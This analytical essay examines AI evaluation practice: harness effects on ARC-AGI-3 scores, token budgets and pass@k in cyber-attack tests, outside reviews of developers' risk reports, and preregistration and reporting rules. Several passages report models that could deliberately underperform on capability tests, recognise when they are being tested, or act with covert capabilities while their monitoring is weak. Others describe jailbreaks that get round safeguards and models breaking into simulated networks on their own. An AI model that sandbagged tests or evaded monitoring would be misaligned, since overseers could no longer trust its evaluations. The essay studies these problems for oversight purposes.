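In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games, although it had already finished a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics. This disappointing result led OpenAI to examine the attempts, and it found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again at each step. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters.

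OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One retains the reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. Customers get a model together with its harness, so a test that disables part of the harness measures something few customers use. This argument is persuasive for a claim about a product. The two settings are general, available to outside developers, and not designed for puzzle games. ARC Prize also later measured a large gain on the semi-private games, and Google's model improved even more than OpenAI's, so it is unlikely that OpenAI had merely found a quirk of the public games.

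ARC Prize uses the standard harness because it wants to compare models through the same minimal interface, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. In July, according to The Decoder, ARC Prize told OpenAI that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But a shared interface can still suit some models better than others. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some features.

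As with the software errors in the debate experiments, the search for such problems is biased, because a company has much more reason to inspect the harness when its model scores badly than when it scores well.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference, but the results table is easy to misread. It lists 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 in a single column, which looks like a gain of 92 points in two months. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, a gain of about 55 points. That is still a very large improvement, but more than a third of the apparent gain came from switching harness.

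OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the claim that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web objected in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the benchmark's own software gave 62.7. Both numbers were correct, and ARC Prize had published them on the same day.

### Harnesses built for the games

The adapter gives a model better access to its own past work. Other harnesses add tools or a method of play, which makes the score even less a measure of the model alone. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, which lets the model run code. Astra wrote programs for individual games, including a maze solver and a simulation of moving patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of model and tools because its human testers had no code interpreter.

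Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan its moves by simulating them in the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3 per cent in the standard harness and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's two settings.

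Part of the 95.35 comes from reruns. Zeng and colleagues first ran the model at extra-high effort, then reran at max effort every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score. They disclose this rule, but it can only raise the result. Suppose a model plays a game perfectly 70 per cent of the time and otherwise scores zero. The rule would raise its average from 70 to 91 without any improvement in its play, because the model would score zero only when both runs failed. The rule also depends on the human baseline, which a player doesn't see, so in this respect the score is an oracle-style metric.

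An engineered harness can also help a much smaller system outscore a leading model run in the standard harness. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, built one around Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model compressed to fit on limited hardware. Its agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. The best submission scored 75.56 per cent on a competition's public leaderboard after nine hours on a single graphics card. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3, but this doesn't make Qwen the stronger model, because Astra had no files or scripts in the standard harness. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design, training and inference choices.

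### Earlier announcements

Disputes of this kind go back at least to OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet announced two scores for o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles. As Willison (2024) quotes him, the system scored 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 compute limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times the compute. Readers could therefore see roughly how much more compute the extra 11.8 points took. Chollet also disclosed that OpenAI had trained the system on the benchmark's public training set.

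The same month, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 and measured about 10 per cent. OpenAI had used a large amount of computation for its figure, Epoch AI used a newer version of the problem set, and OpenAI had tuned the released model for everyday use. It is impossible to tell from the two scores which difference mattered most, but the December figure was a poor guide to what customers would get.

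xAI's launch chart for Grok 3, in February 2025, mixed two inference protocols. For AIME 2025, it showed Grok's score with a vote over 64 answers beside the single-answer score of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. On single answers, o3-mini-high was ahead. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with one another.

Later that month, Anthropic reported two scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond. The model scored 78.2 per cent when it reasoned at length before giving a single answer. It scored 84.8 per cent with parallel sampling, which used computation equivalent to 256 samples and a learned scoring model to choose among the answers. Anthropic labelled the two scores clearly and said that customers could not yet use the parallel method. OpenAI's argument about products would therefore support using the lower score.

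### How many attempts, and how many failures

A count of successes is also hard to interpret without the number of problems attempted. In October 2026, OpenAI released results from a model that had made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had attempted about 4,000, mostly with one prompt each, so it made progress on roughly 9 per cent. Without the total, readers might assume that the model could make progress on almost any problem. If it had attempted 40,000, the same 372 results would imply a success rate below 1 per cent.

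The number of prompts matters for a similar reason. A 9 per cent success rate with one prompt per problem helps a mathematician decide whether a single try is worthwhile. If OpenAI had prompted the model a hundred times per problem and counted any success, the 9 per cent would be closer to a pass@100 score, and a single try might almost always fail.

*Humanity's First Exam* tests how dependable models are on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of them correctly on one try. The average fell to 86 per cent when Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on repeated tries and close variants of each question. Small error rates are enough to cause such a fall. A model with a 97 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would get five independent tries all right on 0.97^5, or about 86 per cent, of the questions. The stricter score is more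 useful to a company that wants to leave a task to the model.

### When two scores are comparable

To compare two headline scores, a reader needs to know whether they came from the same questions and harness, and whether the tested model is the one on sale. The reader also needs the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among them, the effort setting and the cost. If the harnesses differ, the reader should also know whether each company could use its own adaptation or only one did.

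ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which predates ARC Prize's publication of adapted scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, 32.5 points higher. But that was Astra's best result across six effort levels, whereas ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort. At high effort, Astra scored 54.8 per cent, which reduces its lead to 24.6 points.

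The choice of effort level can also change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable 5.2 leads the index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis at max effort, but only ties with its rivals at the next level down. He calls the charts in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 announcement "somewhat selected". In most of them, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have similar top scores, but OpenAI's models reach any given score at a much lower price. Each company also defines its own effort labels, so comparing two models at "high" may give one far more computation than the other.

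## Tests for dangerous capabilities

A company announcing a model usually wants a high score, but when it tests whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon, a low score is often more convenient because it supports the case for release. Researchers have as many free choices in these tests as in other evaluations, but here underestimating a model's capabilities is the more dangerous error. Few attempts, a small token budget or a weak harness can make a capable model look harmless, just as a poor prompt can make self-consistency look worse than a new method.

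Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to perform as well as it can. It can fall short without any dishonesty, because a team that gets a reassuring result has little reason to spend another month trying to overturn it. Developers may also want a high score so they can advertise the model's ability, so the likely direction of the bias depends on what they are claiming.

### Can, cannot and safeguarded

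When a developer claims that a model can do something dangerous, one genuine success is enough to establish the claim under the conditions of the test. Testers overstate the model's ability if they make the task easier than the real one, for example by planting a weakness for the model to find or by helping when it gets stuck.

It is much harder to show that a model cannot do something than that it can. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts will see no successes 82 per cent of the time (0.98^10). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 2 per cent, the tester needs 149 attempts without a success, and those cover only one prompt, one harness and one budget. Recording refusals as failures causes another error, because the score then reflects the model's safeguards more than its ability.

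*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and that developers should report it as a lower bound and state the elicitation conditions. It adds that models can deliberately underperform on such tests, a problem that a weak baseline in a methods paper doesn't have. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concludes that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

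Trying many variants inflates scores in methods papers, but it is good practice in a safety test because an attacker may try many too. The tester can remove the luck from the best score by running the best-scoring variant again on fresh attempts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for evidence that developers' elicitation matches what attackers would do. It gave one framework half marks because the developer listed suitable techniques, such as fine-tuning and tool use, but did not show that they were comprehensive enough.

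A developer can also concede that a model is capable but claim that safeguards reduce the risk. This claim looks stronger if the testers attack the safeguards half-heartedly, or only in ways that the developer has already trained the model to resist. It also matters whether the tests measure success per request or over several attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber-security jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards), compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of ten requests would succeed 59 per cent of the time. Real requests are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the refusal rate per request alone.

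### What a token limit hides

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, worked with the company Irregular to test models on private cyber-security tasks with far larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

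AISI warns that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the token limit. If a company's policy required extra precautions at 20 per cent, the model would stay below that threshold in any test with a limit under about 14 million tokens. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60, but testing becomes expensive when many tasks are each repeated many times.

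A fixed token limit distorts results most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens models need rises roughly in proportion to the time skilled people take. It estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80 per cent chance of completing a cyber-security task that takes a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same chance on a task that takes 14 hours. These estimates are approximate because they come from a fitted curve, but the difference is large. Models also seem to improve faster at the larger budget, where the trend for those released over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper.

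One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped every run at 10 million tokens could truthfully have reported that no model had succeeded.

More tokens do not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cyber-security, and compared the usual published budget with a larger one:

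| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems. On HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference, at least with this harness. The gain on SWE-bench Pro was also small, but that is because its usual budget was already generous. AISI reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Researchers can therefore make extra computation look important or useless on the same benchmark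 by choosing the starting budget.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gains continue as the inference budget grows. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau for seven models on two simulated attacks. MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levelled off past some budget for models from every release period. Both can be right, because MIRI also found that the largest useful budget has grown over time, and the plateau may lie beyond the budgets in the attack study. Testers can check for a plateau by plotting the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score understates what the model can do.

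### An attacker who can try again

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, usually overstates how useful a model is, because an ordinary user can't tell which answer is right. But some attackers, such as a person trying to break into a computer system, will generally know when an attempt has worked. If failed attempts also take few resources and don't harm the attacker, pass@k is the right measure of the danger.

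If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). At $10 an attempt, the average in AISI's tests, this would cost $1,000. A developer that reported only the 2 per cent would make the model seem far less useful to this attacker than it is.

A model's average success rate can be used to calculate how much an attacker gains by retrying only if the attempts are independent. A model that always succeeds against 2 per cent of targets and never against the others has the same average as one that succeeds 2 per cent of the time against every target, but with the first model, an attacker with one target gains nothing by retrying. Testers have to repeat the same task to tell the two apart.

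The 87 per cent figure also assumes that each attempt gets a full budget. When McFadyen and colleagues divided one large budget among ten shorter attempts, the chance of at least one success rose from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, however, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A hundred attempts that share one budget may therefore be much less dangerous than a hundred with a full budget each.

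Recognising success is harder when the attacker wants expert knowledge. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the models got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Even for the lower figure, a question counted as solved if any submission was right. A novice who can't judge the answers would do worse, so pass@k overstates the danger from such a person.

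Failed attempts may also alert the victim. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt exposes the attacker and ends the series. With unlimited attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

This is the formula for the ceiling set by a faulty verifier, with detection in place of a wrongly accepted answer. For p = 2 per cent and at most 100 attempts, the results are:

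| Chance that a failure ends the series | Chance of success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 100% | 2% |

When defenders catch half of the failures, pass@1 is close to the attacker's real chances and pass@100 is far off. Pass@1 is also more relevant when each failure is expensive or uses up materials that are hard to replace. A safety test therefore needs to specify what the attacker would lose by failing, as well as how often the model fails.

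In AISI's first successful run of The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. At that rate, five attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success if attempts were independent and failures had no consequences. But the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

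Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer checkpoint of the model later completed both simulations. The checkpoint may have succeeded because it was more capable, rather than because of better elicitation, but the first failure was still a poor predictor of what the model would soon do.

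### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder simulations. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had broken into AISI's hardest simulation, a company network with stronger security, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI disclosed several conditions that affect what can be concluded from these results.

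The first is the phrase "every completed run". GPT-6 Astra started a twelfth run, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it. Excluding that run is reasonable if the model did not cause the problem. Counting the run as a failure would lower the score from 100 to 92 per cent, which would hardly change the conclusion.

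Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is above 78 per cent. They do not give its success rate on company networks in general, because all the runs used the same network. AISI's 12 runs are like 12 attempts at a single question in the earlier AIME calculation.

For its technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off the models' cyber-security safeguards. This was the right choice for measuring what the models can do, since refusals would have hidden their ability. The results are also relevant to attackers who have found a way round the safeguards, but they don't show how often ordinary customers could get the same help. AISI states in the abstract that the safeguards were off, whereas Kim and colleagues reported their lower self-correction scores only in the text and an appendix.

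There were no active defenders, so the results apply to a hardened network that nobody is watching. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports median run times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The absence of defenders probably matters a great deal, because runs this long would give a security team time to notice something. These runs provide no estimate of how often it would notice, which is d in the formula above.

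A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, which made the task easier by an unknown amount. Only a rerun without the error would show how many of the 23 successes depended on it. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, provided that Sol had the same extra access.

Other conditions make the result stronger. Unlike in its earlier simulations, AISI had not planted a route for the models to find, so nobody could be certain beforehand that one existed. If every model had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret. Two models succeeded, which showed that the network was vulnerable and makes Sol's failures more informative. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive as saying that the models succeeded the first time AISI tested them, so this is unlikely to be the best result from many set-ups.

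The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs was $168, and none of the runs failed, which makes the cost easier to interpret. For tests where some runs fail, AISI describes a measure proposed by Irregular, which divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This includes the failed runs, which an attacker also has to pay for. If GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in only 2 per cent of runs at $168 each, a success would have cost about $8,400. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline comes from the fastest of the 12 runs, which cost about $50. The article also gives the median, which is a better guide to what another run would take.

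AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models' cyber capability "Critical". The tests had no defenders and gave the models extra access, so that rating might be too cautious. If a model had failed under such favourable conditions, with plenty of tokens and good elicitation, that would have been unusually good evidence that it was not dangerous in this way. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so later changes to the model could also alter the result.

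### Evidence that readers cannot see

AISI disclosed enough for readers to judge its test. Developers often base safety claims on private evidence, and an outside reviewer may then be the public's only check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The first in its chain of claims is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the abilities they would need to do harm unnoticed.

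METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement therefore depends on a claim about what the models cannot do, and weak elicitation makes such claims too reassuring. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

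The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even though the report contained no false statements. The public can learn from the review that the withheld examples make the monitoring look weaker, but not how much weaker.

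For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's report and ran no tests. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. A veto can bias the public record even without edits, because unfavourable reviews may go unpublished. This review was published with its criticisms, which is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto that way here.

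METR had more access for two reviews in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a plausible reason. METR published its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they have to trust METR's judgement but can't check whether they would share it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

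Outside reviews can also depend on the developer's choices. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. If Anthropic had run some of the 212 benchmarks with too small a budget or a poor harness, METR would have had little time to find out.

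*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed the ties itself. The October review shows that METR can still publish unwelcome conclusions, but it does not answer the objection about authority. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, an earlier problem that more independent reviewers would not solve.

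## Reporting rules and preregistration

Papers on reasoning methods need rules about what to decide before a test and what to disclose afterwards. Companies need such rules too if they are to make standardised claims about risk, as Cotra proposes. Psychologists have tried them for more than a decade, with mixed results.

### What psychology tried

Vaccaro traces the reforms to 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration repeated a large set of published psychology studies. Results were significant in 97 per cent of the original studies but only 36 per cent of the replications, and the effects in the replications were about half as large.

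One remedy was preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a hypothesis, data and analysis before they see results. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome, so researchers gain much less from a positive result.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Ninety-six per cent of the ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, which would explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

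The evidence for preregistration without a promise to publish is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they reported positive results about as often and their effects were no smaller. Vaccaro cites this study as evidence that the reforms are working, but its main results don't support that claim.

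One likely reason is that researchers don't always follow their plans. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a journal's preregistration badge. Only two had no deviations from the plan. Of the others, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. Plans can also be too vague to constrain the analysis. A team that registers a test "on competition mathematics, with a suitable prompt and temperature" can still choose almost any problem set, prompt and temperature within that description.

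### A model that anyone can try first

Psychologists usually register a study before its data exist, but researchers can test a released language model before they register anything. A team could privately run 60 variants, register the best one, then run it again and present the rerun as the first test. The team would have followed its registered plan exactly, and readers would have no way to detect the earlier search.

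Horton and colleagues concluded that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, because cheap experiments make it easier to search for a result without disclosing the search. She compares these experiments to meta-analyses, which combine published studies. Researchers can also try out a meta-analysis before registering it, yet registering meta-analyses is now widely endorsed.

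Her template for experiments with AI agents covers the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings and the treatment of refusals. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests. If they plan to check a result on several models or prompts, they must list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. Researchers can still lie about the pilot tests, but lying in a dated public record is riskier than leaving something out of a paper.

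*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a rule that depends less on trust. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible model families, and run the real test on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't search for a variant that suits that model because it hasn't been released when they register.

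To test the rule, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether a person or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews, all from 2020, before public chatbots. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories, though neither day was lower on average. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. It counted a "hack" if a model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI, or chose the second day in at least 53 per cent of the pairs.

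On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task. The team also registered its own experiment on 25 March 2026. Grok 4.20 came out six days later, and six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed on it.

These rates are easier to interpret next to the success rate of an arbitrary combination, which can be calculated from the published results. In the diary task, 24 per cent of all usable results were hacks. Combinations that had hacked one model hacked the next 27 per cent of the time, so choosing one that had already worked gave almost no advantage. In the review task, the overall rate was 12 per cent and the rate for combinations that had already worked was 26 per cent, so some of the advantage carried over.

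The 27 per cent that passed in the diary task also reflects a low threshold. In 100 coin flips, chance alone gives 53 or more heads 31 per cent of the time. A conventional significance test would have required 59 per cent, which only two of the 184 usable diary results reached. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small biases than about false claims of significance.

Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one combination. The median wait for someone who registered on a random day in the study period would have been only about ten days.

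Both tasks had only two possible answers, and reasoning methods raise further difficulties. A method might show no gain on the next model because that model already solves nearly every question, even if the earlier gain was real. The rule also does little to constrain a company's own researchers, who can query the model before its release. New questions would help with both difficulties. A team could register its method and baseline before the next AIME, then run both once the problems are published, although a test of 30 problems would still detect only large gains.

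### Rules for reasoning papers

Registration is of little use if the paper doesn't describe the procedure fully. Hariri and colleagues want researchers to report the whole inference protocol, including easily overlooked details such as which answer the program submits when two tie for the most votes, and what it submits when no answer is readable. If the program uses a confidence threshold, the team should set it using questions that aren't in the test set.

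Good reporting rules would also require claims about capability to rest on the accuracy of submitted answers, reported separately from diagnostics such as pass@k. Stored answers are enough to compare selection rules, but showing that a method saves computation by stopping early requires each method to generate its own answers.

Hariri and colleagues divide the total cost as follows:

total cost = generation + scoring + control + final decision

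Control is the work of deciding whether to continue. Total compute also includes verifier calls and any answers the program generates and discards. Scoring can take more compute than generation. For example, a rule that compares every pair among 80 answers needs 3,160 comparisons. The team's graph of a language-model verifier counts only generated answers on its horizontal axis, as noted in the caption, so readers can't use it to compare total compute.

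Shared data can make comparisons faster and fairer. *FEval-TTC* (Rumiantsev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides stored answers from 13 models to the questions in 16 data sets, usually 40 answers per question. Everyone uses the same prompts, extracted answers and price list, so a team can't give the baseline a worse prompt by accident. Generating 20 answers to each GSM8K question can take seven hours with one of the models, but evaluating a vote over the stored answers takes seconds.

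FEval-TTC doesn't solve every accounting problem. For one model on a set of algebra questions, it lists voting at 78.7 per cent and Best-of-N at 60.6, both at $1.76. The identical prices suggest that scoring the answers for Best-of-N was free or left out of the price. Stored answers also can't be used for a new debate or revision, which needs new text. If a test takes seconds, a team can try thousands of selection rules on the same questions, which makes the winner's curse worse unless the team holds some questions back.

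Papers should release every sampled answer so that outsiders can recalculate the vote, try another baseline or check how the program parsed a reply. Hariri and colleagues released 1,403,520 attempts for these purposes. Papers should also state how many variants the team tried, because even a complete release of the final runs doesn't reveal abandoned prompts. A held-out test such as SIREN can then measure how much the search over variants actually improved results.

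### Rules for safety claims

The most detailed reporting standard for dangerous capabilities is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with advice from 23 experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. For full credit, developers must explain how they chose any subset of questions, describe the elicitation and token limits, state the number of runs and give results under other conditions. They must also state which scores would indicate danger or safety, and whether they set those thresholds before the test.

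STREAM is voluntary and covers only how tests are reported. A developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a poor test, although readers would then be able to see that it was poor.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the STREAM standard, applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. Even so, there were seven criteria that none of them met, including full details of elicitation and a statement of what result would overturn the developer's conclusion.

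Reports should explain how a test's answer format might affect the results, because the format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which models picked a single answer. When the test's developer required models to find every correct option, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35, an improvement the easier format had hidden. OpenAI named the format it used but didn't explain how it might affect the result. The developer had not yet published its recommended method, so OpenAI was not ignoring known advice.

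Other bodies have since produced their own guidance. EvalEval presents Evaluation Cards, a 2026 proposal, through a public collection of results where readers can report errors and see corrections. The testing organisation SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments, as well as its own principles. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, data sets and protocol.

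Laws are less specific. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A summary that left out a low token limit would probably comply, unless it breached the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

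New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers' duties include publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate their tests. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law and appear to have dropped that duty.

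Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor who examined the elicitation could find a weak test, but might miss it by checking only whether the company had followed its own framework.

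| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration and the rules for reasoning papers | Voluntary, unless a journal or conference requires them | Plans, protocols, costs and released answers |
| STREAM | Voluntary | Detailed reporting of chemical and biological tests |
| SB 53 | Binding on large developers now | Frameworks, and summaries of risk assessments and results |
| RAISE Act | Binding on large developers from January 2027 | Frameworks and incident reports |
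| SB 315 | Binding on large developers from January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The binding rules let developers choose the token budget, the harness and the number of attempts. These rules don't apply to university teams that publish reasoning methods.

### A specimen disclosure

Compare, the imaginary method described earlier, has a model write eight answers, read them together and then write a final one. Its inventors could put everything a reader needs in a table like this, with invented numbers:

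| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Registered on 1 March; test problems published on 10 March |
| Model | Exact version of an open model |
| Questions | All 500 test problems; 200 older ones for tuning |
| Protocol | Eight answers at temperature 0.7, then one call that reads them; prompts released |
| Stopping and fallback | Always nine calls; if the last reply is unreadable (6 cases), the most frequent earlier answer |
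| Use of correct answers | Only for final scoring |
| Variants tried | 72 of Compare and 12 of voting, all on the tuning problems |
| Cost per question | 18,000 tokens written and 17,800 read |
| Baseline | Vote over 11 answers: 22,000 tokens written and 2,200 read |
| Submitted answers correct | Compare 64.2%, vote 62.8%, single answer 55.0% |
| Lead over the vote | 1.4 points (95% interval −1.5 to 4.3) |
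| Diagnostic | At least one of the eight answers right: 75.4% |
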